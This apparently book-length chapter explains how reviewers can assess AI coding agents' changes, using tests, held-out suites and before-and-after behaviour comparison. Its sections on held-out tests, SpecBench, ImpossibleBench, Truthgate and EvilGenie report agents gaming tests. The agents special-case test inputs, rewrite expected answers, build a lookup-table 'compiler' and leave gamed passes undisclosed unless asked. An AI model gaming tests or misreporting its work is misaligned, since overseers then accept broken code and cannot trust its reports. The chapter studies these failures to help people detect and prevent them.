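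Four people rated 70 of the GPT-5 mini tests on whether they checked behaviour that matters, and the average score was 4.54 out of 5. But the changes in the benchmark were fixes that projects had already accepted, so the new code usually showed the correct behaviour. When an agent's change hasn't been reviewed, the reviewer still needs to find out whether its behaviour is correct.

### Adding, altering and deleting tests

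A project's older tests are valuable evidence because their expected answers were written before the change, but someone has to update any that no longer match the intended behavior. For example, once the library introduces its limit, an old test that expects 20 dollars for a book 100 days late is wrong.

Milanese and colleagues compared how agents and people treat tests in 114,134 merged pull requests from 391 Java projects. Agents contributed to 18,375 of the pull requests. For changes of the same size in the same project, 55.0% of pull requests with an agent changed test code, compared with 45.8% of those without one. Without these controls, the rates were nearly equal (60.1% with an agent and 59.4% without) because agents did more of their work in projects with less testing.

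Out of every 100 pull requests, about seven to ten more added a new test when an agent was involved, five to eight fewer changed an existing test, and one to four fewer deleted one. Fewer changes to old tests may reassure a reviewer who worries about agents tampering with them, but could also leave obsolete tests for people to sort out. Milanese and colleagues did not follow projects long enough to see whether obsolete tests accumulate.

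The new tests were similar whether or not agents helped to add them. Of the tests agents helped to add, 6.4% had no explicit oracle (a check that the code did what it should), compared with 10.6% of those people added alone. Without any such check, a test fails only if the code crashes. Some of the gap may come from people putting their checks in separate helper functions, because the count didn't include those checks.

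Only 0.79% of altered tests lost their oracle altogether when an agent had taken part, and 0.49% when none had. These cases were concentrated in a few projects, and in some of those projects agents removed oracles far more often than people did, so a particular team can't rely on the low average. The figures also cover only merged pull requests, which leaves out tests bad enough for a reviewer to reject the change.

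### Passing changes that maintainers would reject

A March 2026 study examined whether passing automated tests can substitute for review by a maintainer. Four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three widely used Python projects, judged 296 AI-written pull requests that attempted tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's automated tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each pull request.

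The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human-written fixes, which the projects had merged years before, and would merge only 68% of them. Some of their rejections therefore reflect changing standards or personal judgement, so the researchers divided each agent's acceptance rate by 68% to adjust for this. For example, an agent whose changes the maintainers would merge 34% of the time scored 50%.

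After this adjustment, the agents scored on average 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than on the automated tests. Maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests.

That does not mean half of them were defective. The maintainers had three main kinds of reasons for rejection: poor code quality, damage to other parts of the program, and failure to solve the original problem. Tests are supposed to catch the last two, and in these cases they did not. Ordinary tests do not measure whether code is wordy or ignores a project's conventions, so a rejection on those grounds shows a limit in what the tests cover, not an error in them.

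The conditions also differed from normal work. Agents had one attempt and, unlike human contributors, could not respond to comments. The maintainers could not run the projects' usual automated checks, although the researchers told them that the changes had passed a set of tests. The maintainers also ignored missing tests, which favoured the agents.

The agents are also old, with models ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all released by autumn 2025. The study is good evidence that test results and maintainers' judgments can differ widely, but the figure of one half should not be applied to the agents of late 2026.

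Newer benchmarks are designed to measure directly whether maintainers would accept a change. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* describes a benchmark for which more than 20 open-source developers set tasks from their own projects and defined what they would merge. The criteria include correctness, test quality, style, and whether the change stays within its task. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, a submission in that version scores zero if it fails any essential criterion. Cognition sells a coding agent, so it has an interest in the results. The combined score also doesn't show how many test-passing changes a maintainer would refuse, so it does not replace the March figure.

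### Performance fixes

A change meant to make a program faster shouldn't change its output. Ordinary tests should therefore pass both before and after the change, so they can't show whether it made the program faster. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines 1,262 such changes that six coding agents had submitted to public projects by October 2025.

One was for wavesurfer.js, a tool for displaying audio. The agent's fix was meant to store frequency data so that the program would not have to recalculate it each time a user zoomed. The owner merged it without review four minutes after opening it. But the new code never stored anything, so the program kept recalculating the data for decoded audio. Any test that checked only the picture on the screen would have passed.

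Qi and colleagues re-ran 30 merged fixes that had come with test changes. They timed the old and new versions 12 times each at each of three input sizes. At the largest size, 18 fixes delivered the claimed improvement, three sped up the program by less than claimed, and nine showed no significant gain or made the program slower.

The tests that came with the fixes could not have distinguished these groups. In 17 of the 28 cases where the tests ran on the old code, they passed. Only two of the 30 fixes had tests that failed on the old code for a performance-related reason. Tests that pass on both versions can still guard against breakage, but they don't show that the code got faster.

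Some fixes did include a timing test, but the limit was so loose that passing showed little. In rsbuild, a tool for building web applications, a test required a function to process 100 file paths within 100 milliseconds. Before the fix, the function took about 41 microseconds, so it could have become 2,000 times slower and still passed.

High coverage did not indicate success either. The tests ran every relevant changed line in ten of the 30 fixes. Eight of those ten failed to deliver in full, compared with four of the other 20. This does not mean that high coverage is harmful, because the fully covered fixes were mostly edits of one to five lines, which are easy to cover and seldom make much difference to speed.

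The tests also missed changes in what the programs did. Qi and colleagues generated more tests for the changed lines and found that 14 of the 30 fixes altered the program's behaviour in ways their descriptions did not mention. One fix sped up a search through a stored list, but the search could no longer find an item if the items had been added in descending order.

The sample is small, and Qi and colleagues chose fixes they could build and run in isolation. This favours small edits, so the failure rate may be higher than for performance fixes in general. The finding about the tests is more reliable because it depends on what those tests could detect, not on how often fixes fail.

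Across the larger set, acceptance had no detectable connection with the tests. Projects merged 55% of the fixes that changed tests and 58% of those that did not. It did rise with the agent's record in the project:

| The agent's earlier pull requests in the project | Fixes accepted |
|---|---|
| None | 37% |
| Some, but none merged | 31% |
| 1 to 4 merged | 51% |
| 5 to 19 merged | 58% |
| 20 or more merged | 70% |

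This resembles trusting the author more than accepting a change on evidence. Trust may be reasonable if an agent has done well on similar work. But some of these projects belong to people who habitually merge their own agent's changes, and a record of changes merged that way is weak evidence of quality.

Security-related pull requests by AI had about half the odds of being merged if they included test code, according to *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026). The paper suggests that the tests may have been noisy or unconvincing. Reviewers might be right to discount such tests, given how many pass on the old code. The discount doesn't seem to come from inexperience. Reviewers surveyed in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* were less willing to accept AI-written changes that had passed every automated check, and the survey found no evidence that the size of this reluctance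 differed between experienced reviewers and others.

### Correct changes that fail

Tests can also fail correct code. Suppose an agent correctly fixes the bug that caused the library's negative fines, but a test requires the program to call a function named `clip_days` because an earlier programmer solved the problem that way. The fix fails the test even though it charges every borrower the right amount.

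OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of 731 programming tasks that grades agents with tests from real projects. An automated pipeline marked 27.4% of the tasks as broken, and a panel of experienced engineers marked 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% are broken and no longer recommends the benchmark.

The tasks had four main problems. Some tests were too strict and demanded details that the task description never mentioned. Some descriptions left out requirements, and others were misleading. Finally, some tests checked too little, so incomplete work passed. The engineers named this last problem as the most common fault in 9.4% of all the tasks, more than twice the pipeline's 4.1%.

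OpenAI says the strict tests arise because a programmer who writes a test alongside a change wants to confirm that particular change and may not think about other correct ways to do the same thing. This is less of a problem when one person writes both the test and the code, but it becomes serious when an agent has to satisfy a test that someone wrote for different code.

How often tests reject valid changes depends on the tests. In the March study, the 31 changes that had failed the automated tests covered 27 tasks, and the maintainers found a valid change for only one of those tasks. People had already screened that benchmark for tests that reject valid fixes, but most companies have not screened their own tests this way.

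Over-strict tests waste effort and make a pass weaker evidence that the code is correct. In the earlier calculation with an honest author, the tests stopped 5% of the good changes, and 2.3% of the merged changes were defective. If the same tests stopped 30% of the good changes, 3.1% of the merged changes would be defective, because the team would merge fewer good ones. An agent facing a test that rejects correct code also has a reason to alter the test or write code just to satisfy it.

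### What a reviewer can ask

Developers who took part in *To Copilot and Beyond* (2026) wanted a short report with each change, showing which altered behaviour was still untested. Existing tools can produce much of that report, and a reviewer can use it without reading the code.

| Question | How to get the answer | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Which tests fail on the old code? | Run the new tests on both versions | None of them do |
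| Where did the expected answers come from? | Ask for a rule, an example or a person who knows | They came from running the new code |
| Which changed lines does no test run? | Run a coverage tool on the change | The untested lines handle money, access or deletion |
| Do the tests fail if the changed function does nothing? | Replace its body with a fixed value | They still pass |
| Which small planted faults survive? | Run a mutation tool on the changed lines | The survivors concern a limit or an exception to a rule |
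| What happened to the older tests? | List those that the change altered or deleted | An expected answer changed without a stated reason |
| Is a claimed speed-up real? | Time both versions on inputs of realistic size | The only evidence is that the tests pass |

Where the expected answers came from matters most, because code and tests that share a mistake can pass all the other checks. It is also the only question that no tool can answer alone. For the library's limit on fines, the test for 100 days late fails on the old code, the tests cover every line, and replacing the function with a fixed zero makes two of the three tests fail. The mutation report lists one survivor: "replacing 60 with 61 made no difference." A librarian who has never seen the program can ask why that line mentions 60 days, when a borrower reaches the limit after 50.

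## Tests that the code's author can see or shape

An agent that can read the library's two tests has access to the answers its code must give, so a pass is weaker evidence that the repair is genuine. A pass may be no evidence if the agent can also edit the tests.

The agent may fit the code to the tests, as in the repair that returns zero only when a book is exactly three days early. Or it may alter the tests, for instance by changing the expected fine from zero to minus 60 cents so that the original buggy code passes. Both are *test gaming*, making the tests pass without doing what the specification requires. An agent can also produce a misleading pass in good faith if it misreads the library's rules and makes the same mistake in both its code and its test.

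These problems need different remedies. A *held-out test*, which the code's author cannot see while writing the code, would expose the special case if it checked a book two days early. Restoring the original test file before the final run would undo any changes made to it. Neither remedy would catch the misreading if the agent that misread the rules also wrote all the tests.

### The gap between visible and held-out tests

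When an agent fits code to the tests it can see, the code does worse on tests it can't see. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) defines a gap as the share of visible tests a program passes minus the share of held-out tests it passes. The three-days-early repair passes both of the library's visible tests. Suppose the library holds back four more, for books two days early, ten days early, on time and six days late. The repair passes only the last two, so its gap is 100% minus 50%, or 50 percentage points. A genuine repair passes all six, so its gap is zero.

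*SpecBench* has 30 large programming tasks, the biggest of which is an operating system kernel. Each comes with a written specification and visible tests that mostly exercise one feature at a time. The held-out tests combine the same features. In the database task, for example, the visible tests check table joins and row grouping separately, while a held-out test uses both in one query. The specification requires the program to handle such combinations.

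Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, whichever model they used, so those results hardly separated good programs from bad ones. The held-out results did separate them, and the gap between visible and held-out scores was larger for weaker models. The gap also grew with the size of the task. The largest gap was 21 points where the reference solution had fewer than 10,000 lines, and 100 points where it had more than 25,000. At the 90th percentile, the gap grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in size, though size explained only about a fifth of the variation. This is a problem for acceptance on evidence, because people are least able to read the largest programs.

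In the most extreme case, the task was to write a compiler, which translates source code into instructions a machine can run. The agent ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the results in a 2,900-line table, and wrote a "compiler" that looked up the answers there. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search software managing the run selected the table because it scored higher on the visible tests. A team that asks several agents for a solution and takes whichever passes the most tests runs the same risk.

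Deliberate exploits like this were rare. More often, agents built features that worked on their own but failed when combined. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones, because its code for grouping rows could not find columns that came from a joined table. Zhao and colleagues call their measure the "reward hacking gap", but accept that this failure was not deliberate.

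The name is also a poor fit for another *SpecBench* result. Claude Opus 4.6 had written a C compiler under human supervision, and nobody had developed it against *SpecBench*. It still had a gap of 14.5 points, mostly because it accepted invalid programs. The visible tests played no part in the compiler's development, so it could not have been fitted to them, and some of the gap must come from incomplete work. The gap is a good measure of how far the visible results overstate a program's quality, but it doesn't show why they do.

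Giving agents more visible tests does not reliably narrow the gap. When Zhao and colleagues added tests that combined features, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task but rose by 25 points on the compiler task.

### Tasks that no honest program can pass

Measuring deliberate gaming is easier with tasks that an honest agent cannot pass. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) creates such tasks by changing the tests in existing benchmarks to contradict the specification. Suppose the library's rules set no fine for an early return, but a test expects a fine of 60 cents. Any code that passes this test breaks the rules, so the right response is to leave the test failing and report that it is wrong.

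Some of these tasks change one expected answer, and others add a second test that contradicts the first. In 2025, GPT-5 passed 76% of the changed-answer tasks drawn from SWE-bench, which uses real software projects, but only 2.9% of those drawn from LiveCodeBench, a set of short, self-contained problems. The model is old now, but such a large difference is a reason to distrust any rate of gaming measured on just one benchmark.

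Ghosh (2026), in *Truthgate*, ran three newer models on the LiveCodeBench version:

| Model | Impossible tasks passed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 39 of 180 | 21.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5 of 180 | 2.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2 of 120 | 1.7% |

No model passed a task with contradictory tests. On the tasks with one changed answer, Sonnet passed 39 of 90 (43%). Every pass came from a special case in the code, much like the three-days-early repair.

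Ghosh examined 55 gamed passes: these 46 and nine more from runs in which the instructions warned that an AI reviewer would check for cheating. After each run, the model had to write a final report on what it had changed, why, and anything the user should know. In all 55 reports, the model named the special case. Without being asked, Sonnet and Opus had disclosed none of their 52, so a reviewer who didn't ask would have seen a passing test and no warning. Haiku had disclosed two of its three. Sonnet and Opus had mostly written no visible text while they worked, so their silence is not good evidence that they meant to hide anything.

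Ghosh also compared two ways to detect these passes. An AI judge, itself Sonnet 5.5, caught all 55. Fixed rules, such as flagging code that contains values from a test, caught 27. Each method also flagged five of 202 honest passes, though most of those flags were for real behaviour, such as trying to install a package. Fixed rules miss special cases that don't repeat the test's values. For example, a repair that waives the fine for any odd number of days early would pass the library's test without mentioning the number three.

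Watching for agents that get stuck would not have helped much. In 16 of the 55 cases, the agent wrote the special case into its first version of the code, before it had run any tests.

These results come from short tasks, one company's models and one set of tools. The judge came from the same model family as the agents. The request for a report invited disclosure, so an ordinary summary might reveal less. The rates also describe what agents do when honest work cannot succeed, so they don't measure how often ordinary passes are false.

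Ordinary projects do contain some impossible tests, though, such as the over-strict ones OpenAI found in SWE-Bench Pro. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) gave coding agents 154 hard problems, nine of which had faulty tests that rejected valid answers or broke the problem's own rules. OpenAI's Codex hard-coded answers to tests on four of those nine problems and on one of the other 145. Anthropic's Claude Code did so on three of the nine and three of the 145. Nine problems is a small sample, but the difference is large enough to suggest that correcting bad tests would remove one cause of gaming.

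Rates of gaming can also change sharply from one model to the next. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) looked for passes on SWE-Bench Pro that agents got by deliberately exploiting the benchmark. Among the passed tasks they compared, the share with at least one such pass was 24% for Claude Opus 4.7, 73% for Claude Fable 5, 11% for Fable 5.1, 68% for GPT-5.6-Sol and zero for GPT-6 Astra. Test conditions differed between models, so these figures don't reliably rank them. But a team that has measured gaming with one model should measure it again when it changes models.

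### Wrong programs that pass held-out tests

Gabor and colleagues also held back 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten. On problems with sound tests, no program with hard-coded answers passed all the held-back tests.

They were worse at catching partial solutions. In three cases, Claude Code, running the older Sonnet 4, wrote a program that did not solve the problem in general but passed every visible and held-out test. Partial solutions in this study included programs that computed the correct answer for small inputs and returned a fixed answer for large ones. If most of the large inputs in the tests happen to have that answer, the program looks correct.

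The held-out tests were a random sample of the same collection as the visible ones, so they missed the same kinds of bugs. In the library example, if all the tests, visible and held-out, concerned books less than 50 days late, a program with no limit on fines would pass every one. *SpecBench* avoids some of this problem because its held-out tests use the program in a different way from the visible ones. A held-out suite therefore needs to be hidden and to cover different cases from the visible tests.

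Held-out tests can also make honest work look like gaming. A few honest programs in *EvilGenie* passed the visible tests but failed one held-out test, for example because they missed an unusual case. Such a failure shows a defect, but not that the agent was gaming the tests. Gabor and colleagues found that AI judges separated gaming from honest mistakes better than held-out tests did. When the tests were sound, GPT-5 as a judge raised one false alarm and missed no known case. However, the judges had only 12 true cases to find. People also mostly checked programs that some method had already flagged, so nobody knows how many cases every method missed.

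### Mistakes that code and tests share

Hiding tests from the code's author doesn't help when the tests' author makes the same mistake. Software engineers have long asked how often separate authors make the same mistake. In the 1980s, some engineers proposed writing several versions of a critical program separately, running them together and taking the majority's answer. The calculations behind this idea assumed that the versions would fail independently.

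*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that assumption. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with one another. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version passed 200 acceptance tests, and then all 27 ran on a million random inputs.

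Of the 27 programs, 23 gave correct results on more than 99.9% of the inputs, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Their individual failure rates imply that, if the failures had been independent, this would have happened on about 126 inputs. On two inputs, eight programs failed together.

About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. For instance, more than one student checked whether three points lie on a straight line by testing for only one of the two angles such points can form. Knight and Leveson thought that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, leading different people to make mistakes in the same places. They did not blame the specification, which they had already corrected after an earlier experiment.

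Supporters of the multi-version approach disputed the study, and the two researchers answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The original paper covered one small program, written mostly by inexperienced programmers, and concluded only that multiple versions may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that they are useless.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI, using 48 working programs from five agent systems in three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many programs, from different agents and in different languages, made the same geometrical mistake. To test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they considered only the circle that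 passes through all three, but a smaller circle can sometimes contain them.

Taking the majority answer of three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Much of that gain came from outvoting one very poor program, which accounted for more than half of all the failures. The 95th percentile barely fell, from 429 failures for single programs to 419 for groups of three. Voting removes a mistake that only one program makes, but not one that two of the three share.

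Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found the same pattern across 12 models and 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and only 24% when all five came from the same model. Rewording the request made almost no difference. Failures overlapped most on unusual inputs, such as the largest allowed value, where a team most needs an independent check.

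The same problem can affect tests as well as comparisons between programs, because whoever writes a test has to work out the right answer for at least one input. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) collected faulty programs that five models had written from task descriptions, then had the models write tests. Tests that a model wrote after the faulty code, in the same conversation, detected about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests it wrote in a fresh conversation with only the task description.

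Giving the models both the code and the description was hardly better than giving them the code alone, so they seem to have relied on the code once they could see it. Asking them to reason step by step or check their own tests did not restore the lost detection either.

The number of tests and the share of lines they ran did not explain the difference. In many cases, tests written from the description alone reached the faulty behaviour less often than the other tests, yet they detected more faults. Konstantinou and colleagues suspect that these tests had better expected answers, but they did not measure this directly.

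The faults were hard to find by design, and most of the models were small, so stronger models may well detect more. The comparison between the two ways of working is more useful than either percentage. But tests written from the description alone still missed three quarters of the faults. Starting fresh to write the tests keeps the code from influencing them, but the same model can misread the description both times.

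### A team that forbids code review

*Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) describes a three-person team at StrongDM, a company that sells software for controlling access to computer systems. The team's rules forbid people to write or review code. People supply specifications and examples of use, and agents write and revise the software until it satisfies the checks.

Early on, the team's agents gamed narrow tests by writing code that simply returned "true". McCarthy also notes that an agent can rewrite any test stored alongside the code. So the team began to write *scenarios*, descriptions of a user carrying out a whole task, and often kept them outside the code, where the coding agents cannot see them. An AI model judges the results. The team estimates what share of all attempts at these scenarios would probably satisfy the user, instead of recording a simple pass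 or fail.

To run scenarios in large numbers, the team built working copies of the outside services its software depends on, including Slack, Jira and Google Docs. Agents can run thousands of scenarios an hour against these copies without hitting usage limits or damaging a live system. Willison (2026) reports in *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software* that agents built the copies from the services' public documentation. The team also required each copy to work with the popular libraries that programmers use to connect to the real service, which is a sensible check because the agents did not write those libraries.

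Willison, a programmer who visited the team in October 2025, compares the scenarios to an outside testing team, which is expensive but effective. Willison was surprised that anyone would build security software this way and doubted the economics. McCarthy suggests spending at least $1,000 a day per engineer on AI use, or about $20,000 a month.

Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) objects that AI models both write the code and judge it, so the models that judge it may miss the same mistakes as the models that wrote it. The evidence on shared mistakes supports this objection. The article also raises legal problems. It is unclear who is liable if an intruder gets in through a fault that no person ever saw, and a customer told that the software reached a high satisfaction score has no standard to compare it with. The article warns that people who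 stop reading code may lose the skill needed to investigate a serious failure.

StrongDM's method deals fairly well with agents that fit code to tests or alter the tests. How well it catches shared misreadings depends on where the scenarios come from. A scenario based on a customer's complaint brings in outside knowledge, while one that an agent derived from the same specification may repeat the agent's misreading. McCarthy gives no defect rates, so the account shows that a team can work this way but not how many faulty changes get through.

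### Keeping the tests out of the author's hands

A team can prevent much gaming of tests by limiting the agent's access to them. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini found that hiding the tests cut successful gaming to almost nothing, but agents also solved fewer of the ordinary tasks. Read-only access restored performance on those tasks and stopped agents from altering the tests, but it did not stop them from writing code that special-cased the test inputs.

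A reasonable compromise is to show the agent some tests and hold back others. The team should finalize both sets before the agent starts and run the final check somewhere the agent cannot reach. Ghosh waited until the agent's workspace had shut down, then ran hidden checks on a copy of the finished code, so any changes the agent had made to its own test files would not have affected them.

Held-out tests also become less useful once the agent sees them. If the library's held-out test for a return two days early fails and a reviewer pastes it into a message to the agent, the agent can add a second special case to pass it. The reviewer could instead describe the fault in general terms ("early returns still earn credit") and withhold the exact cases.

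Short instructions also help. With no special instruction, Sonnet 5.5 gamed 22 of 60 impossible tasks. It gamed one when an added sentence told it not to special-case tests, and six when it was told either that a person would review the work or only that the session was being recorded. Sonnet did about as well on ordinary tasks with these instructions as without them, but Ghosh used just 30 such tasks, too few to detect anything but a large loss.

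Giving the agent an acceptable way to stop can also reduce gaming. In *ImpossibleBench*, GPT-5's rate of gaming on one set of tasks fell from 54% to 9% when it could flag a problem for a person, but the option helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1. Instructions only work if the agent follows them, so they are a useful supplement to access controls but a poor substitute.

None of this corrects a misreading. That requires someone other than the code's author to write tests from the specification, preferably before the code exists. Having a new session of the same model write them is an easy improvement over letting the agent test its own code, and using a different model is probably somewhat better. A person who knows what the program is for can add more, because they may know things the specification omits.

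A librarian could spend half an hour listing a dozen loans and the fine for each, without reading any code. The list could include books returned one day early, on time, 50 days late and 51 days late, as well as a schoolchild's overdue book in August, which the written rules may not cover.

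## Comparing behaviour before and after a change

*Behaviour comparison* means running the old and new versions of a program on the same inputs and examining where their outputs differ. The reviewer can ignore every input on which the two versions agree and, for the rest, ask whether the task called for a difference. A librarian who checks the program against a list of a dozen loans has to work out the fine for each one, whereas the old version can supply an answer for any input.

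### The difference set and the intended set

Let *D*, the difference set, be all the inputs on which the old and new versions disagree. Let *I*, the intended set, be all the inputs whose treatment the task meant to alter. Accepting a change requires two things:

1. *D* lies within *I*, so the change altered nothing it should have left alone.
2. The new outputs on *I* are right.

Suppose an online shop takes 10% off orders above $100 and now wants the discount to cover orders of exactly $100 as well. The program treats a refund as a negative amount. An agent submits this change, in which `abs` drops the minus sign from a negative number:

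```
- if amount > 100:
+ if abs(amount) >= 100:
      return amount * 0.90
  return amount
```

| Input | Old output | New output | In *D*? | In *I*? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of $80 | $80 | $80 | No | No |
| Order of $100 | $100 | $90 | Yes | Yes |
| Order of $150 | $135 | $135 | No | No |
| Refund of $80 | −$80 | −$80 | No | No |
| Refund of $120 | −$120 | −$108 | Yes | No |

The shop asked for the difference at $100. The difference on refunds is a fault, because a customer who returns goods that cost them $120 gets back only $108. Refunds weren't in the task description, so a person writing tests might not have thought of them. The comparison exposes the fault without anyone having to specify the correct refund.

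Comparing the two versions cannot show that $90 is the right price for a $100 order. A version that charged $9 would also differ from the old version at that input, so determining which price is correct requires a person or a specification. If the agent had changed nothing, *D* would be empty and so would lie within *I*, but the shop would still lack its new discount.

A reviewer also rarely sees the whole of *D*. One altered refund proves that *D* extends beyond *I*, but *D* may still extend beyond *I* even when a thousand orders match. The strength of a clean comparison as evidence therefore depends on which inputs the team tried.

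### Stored outputs

The simplest method is to save the old version's outputs for a fixed list of inputs and compare each later version's outputs with the saved ones. Programmers call these comparisons *snapshot tests* or *golden tests*. They suit long outputs, such as a whole web page, that nobody would write out by hand.

A fixed list can reveal faults only in the cases it includes, so a shop that saved only orders would miss the fault in refunds. The file of expected outputs also needs updating whenever a task intentionally changes an output. Many tools do this with one command that records everything the new version does, so an agent that can run the command can make −$108 the expected output for a $120 refund. It is safer to generate the file from the old version, where the agent cannot access it, and show the reviewer which entries differ.

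### Generated inputs

A tool can also search for inputs that make the old and new code behave differently. Qi and colleagues did this and found that 14 of 30 merged speed-ups had altered behaviour that no test checked.

*DiffTestGen* (Hu, Cadar and Pradel, 2026) describes a tool that generates tests for the edited lines. Tests often cannot call an edited function directly, so the tool first finds the public functions that lead to those lines. A language model then writes tests that call these public functions, and the tool runs each test on both versions of the code. It counts a difference if only one version raises an error, the two raise different kinds of error, or both finish with different outputs. If some edited lines have still not run, the tool shows the model which ones and asks for more tests.

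The tool measures its progress by *union coverage*, the share of edited lines that a test runs, counting removed lines in the old version and added lines in the new one. Suppose a change removes three lines and adds five. A test that runs two of the removed lines and four of the added ones covers six of the eight edited lines, or 75%. Coverage of the new version alone would ignore the removed lines, even though removing a safety check can matter as much as adding a faulty one.

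DiffTestGen found behavioural differences in 78.2% of 463 pull requests from four Python projects, with an average union coverage of 90.7%. On the 439 pull requests where it could be compared directly with an earlier tool, it found differences in 350, while the earlier tool found them in 251. Giving the earlier tool about five times as many tests raised its count only to 277, so guidance on how to reach the edited code helped more than extra tests did. Using GPT-5 mini, DiffTestGen took about 16 minutes and cost about four cents per pull request.

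High union coverage, like high ordinary coverage, does not mean the tool has found the important differences. The shop's change edits only the `if` line, which every order runs in both versions, so a single $80 order gives 100% union coverage and shows no difference. The remaining fifth of pull requests is also hard to interpret. Where none of the compared tools found a difference, Hu and colleagues judged that most of the changes were of kinds unlikely to affect output, such as reorganised code. But finding no difference does not show whether *D* is empty or the tool missed what was in it.

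Most of the differences were intended. In 70 pull requests, only DiffTestGen had found differences. Hu and colleagues used a language model to compare a sample of these differences with the pull requests' descriptions. The model flagged seven pull requests, five of which contained real faults. The researchers checked only those seven by hand, so the other 63 may contain faults that the model missed.

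### Working out what the task intended

A description such as "fix the discount" leaves much of *I* unstated. *Behavioral Regression Detection for Pull Requests via Structured Oracles* (Fu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes ORION, a system that tries to fill in the rest. For each edited function, a language model lists the behaviour the change should preserve and the behaviour it should alter. ORION then generates tests for both lists and runs them on the old and new versions.

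One example comes from yt-dlp, a program for downloading videos. A change was meant to handle broken links to Vimeo videos by first checking whether each link worked. But it gave the link to the checking function in a format the function could not read, so every link failed the check, including the good ones. Tests of the new feature would have passed because they would have used broken links. ORION's list of preserved behaviour included posts with working Vimeo videos, and a test based on that entry passed before the change and failed after it.

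Fu and colleagues tested ORION on 154 pull requests. Developers had later traced a fault to half of them, and the other half had no known fault. The counts below correspond to the published rates. The last column gives the strength of a pass, using the earlier formula (1 − *s*)/(1 − *f*).

| Method | Faulty changes flagged, of 77 | Sound changes flagged, of 77 | A pass multiplies the odds of a fault by |
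|---|---|---|---|
| ORION, using DeepSeek-V3.2 | 49 | 34 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, judging from the pull request alone | 14 | 5 | 0.88 |
| Claude Code, using Claude Sonnet 5 | 32 | 13 | 0.70 |

ORION caught the most faults, but it also flagged 44% of the sound changes, so a pass from it is weak evidence. Claude Code, using a newer model, did nearly as well by this measure when given the pull request and asked to judge it. ORION's advantage is that its warnings come with tests a reviewer can rerun, but only 38 of its 49 correct warnings rested on evidence related to the fault developers had reported.

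ORION raised warnings far less often on real projects than on the benchmark. Fu and colleagues ran it on 1,459 recently merged pull requests and got 28 warnings, a rate of about 2%. Later changes had already removed the behaviour behind nine of them. Of the other 19, nine looked like real bugs, and maintainers have confirmed eight of those. One bug made a function in NetworkX, a library for analysing networks, return its results the wrong way round. A 2% warning rate is manageable, but the benchmark rate was 44%, so a team should measure its own rate before relying on either figure.

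### "Solved" tasks that behave differently

Comparison can also test how well passing tests show that a fix is correct. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, compared each of 877 AI-written fixes that had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified with the fix the project's developers had written. They used a language model to write tests meant to pass on one fix and fail on the other.

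The two fixes behaved differently in 29.6% of cases. That figure is a minimum for these fixes, since the search used GPT-4o mini and a stronger model might have found more. Wang and colleagues then examined 77 of the 260 divergent fixes by hand:

| Verdict on the AI-written fix | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 22 | 28.6% |
| Correct | 4 | 5.2% |
| Impossible to decide from the available information | 51 | 66.2% |

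One of the wrong fixes was for SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics. SymPy sometimes rejected a point with ordinary coordinates because it misclassified them as imaginary numbers. The developers repaired the check for imaginary numbers. The AI-written fix turned that check off in the affected mode, which stopped the false errors but also let imaginary coordinates through. A generated test with an imaginary coordinate exposed the difference between the two fixes.

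Half of the 22 wrong fixes also passed every other test the project's developers had written. From the sample, Wang and colleagues estimated that 11% of all passing fixes were wrong, which had inflated the tools' scores by about six percentage points. The tools are old, so these rates are weak evidence about current agents.

The 51 undecided cases matter more for review. In one, users of the plotting library Matplotlib could not save a figure to a file and load it again. Both fixes solved that problem, but after loading, one kept the figure's link to its drawing surface and the other left the link empty. The problem report did not mention the link, so nobody could say which behaviour was right. Better tools will find more such differences, but they cannot determine what the person who set the task wanted. A reviewer in a real project can ask that person.

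The divergent fixes also did too much more often than too little. In 27.3% of the sample, the difference came from something extra in the AI-written fix, compared with 5.2% where something was missing. The first condition, that *D* lies within *I*, is meant to catch extra behaviour.

### Replayed and mirrored traffic

Generated inputs may look nothing like what users send. A team that runs an online service can instead record real requests and replay them against both versions.

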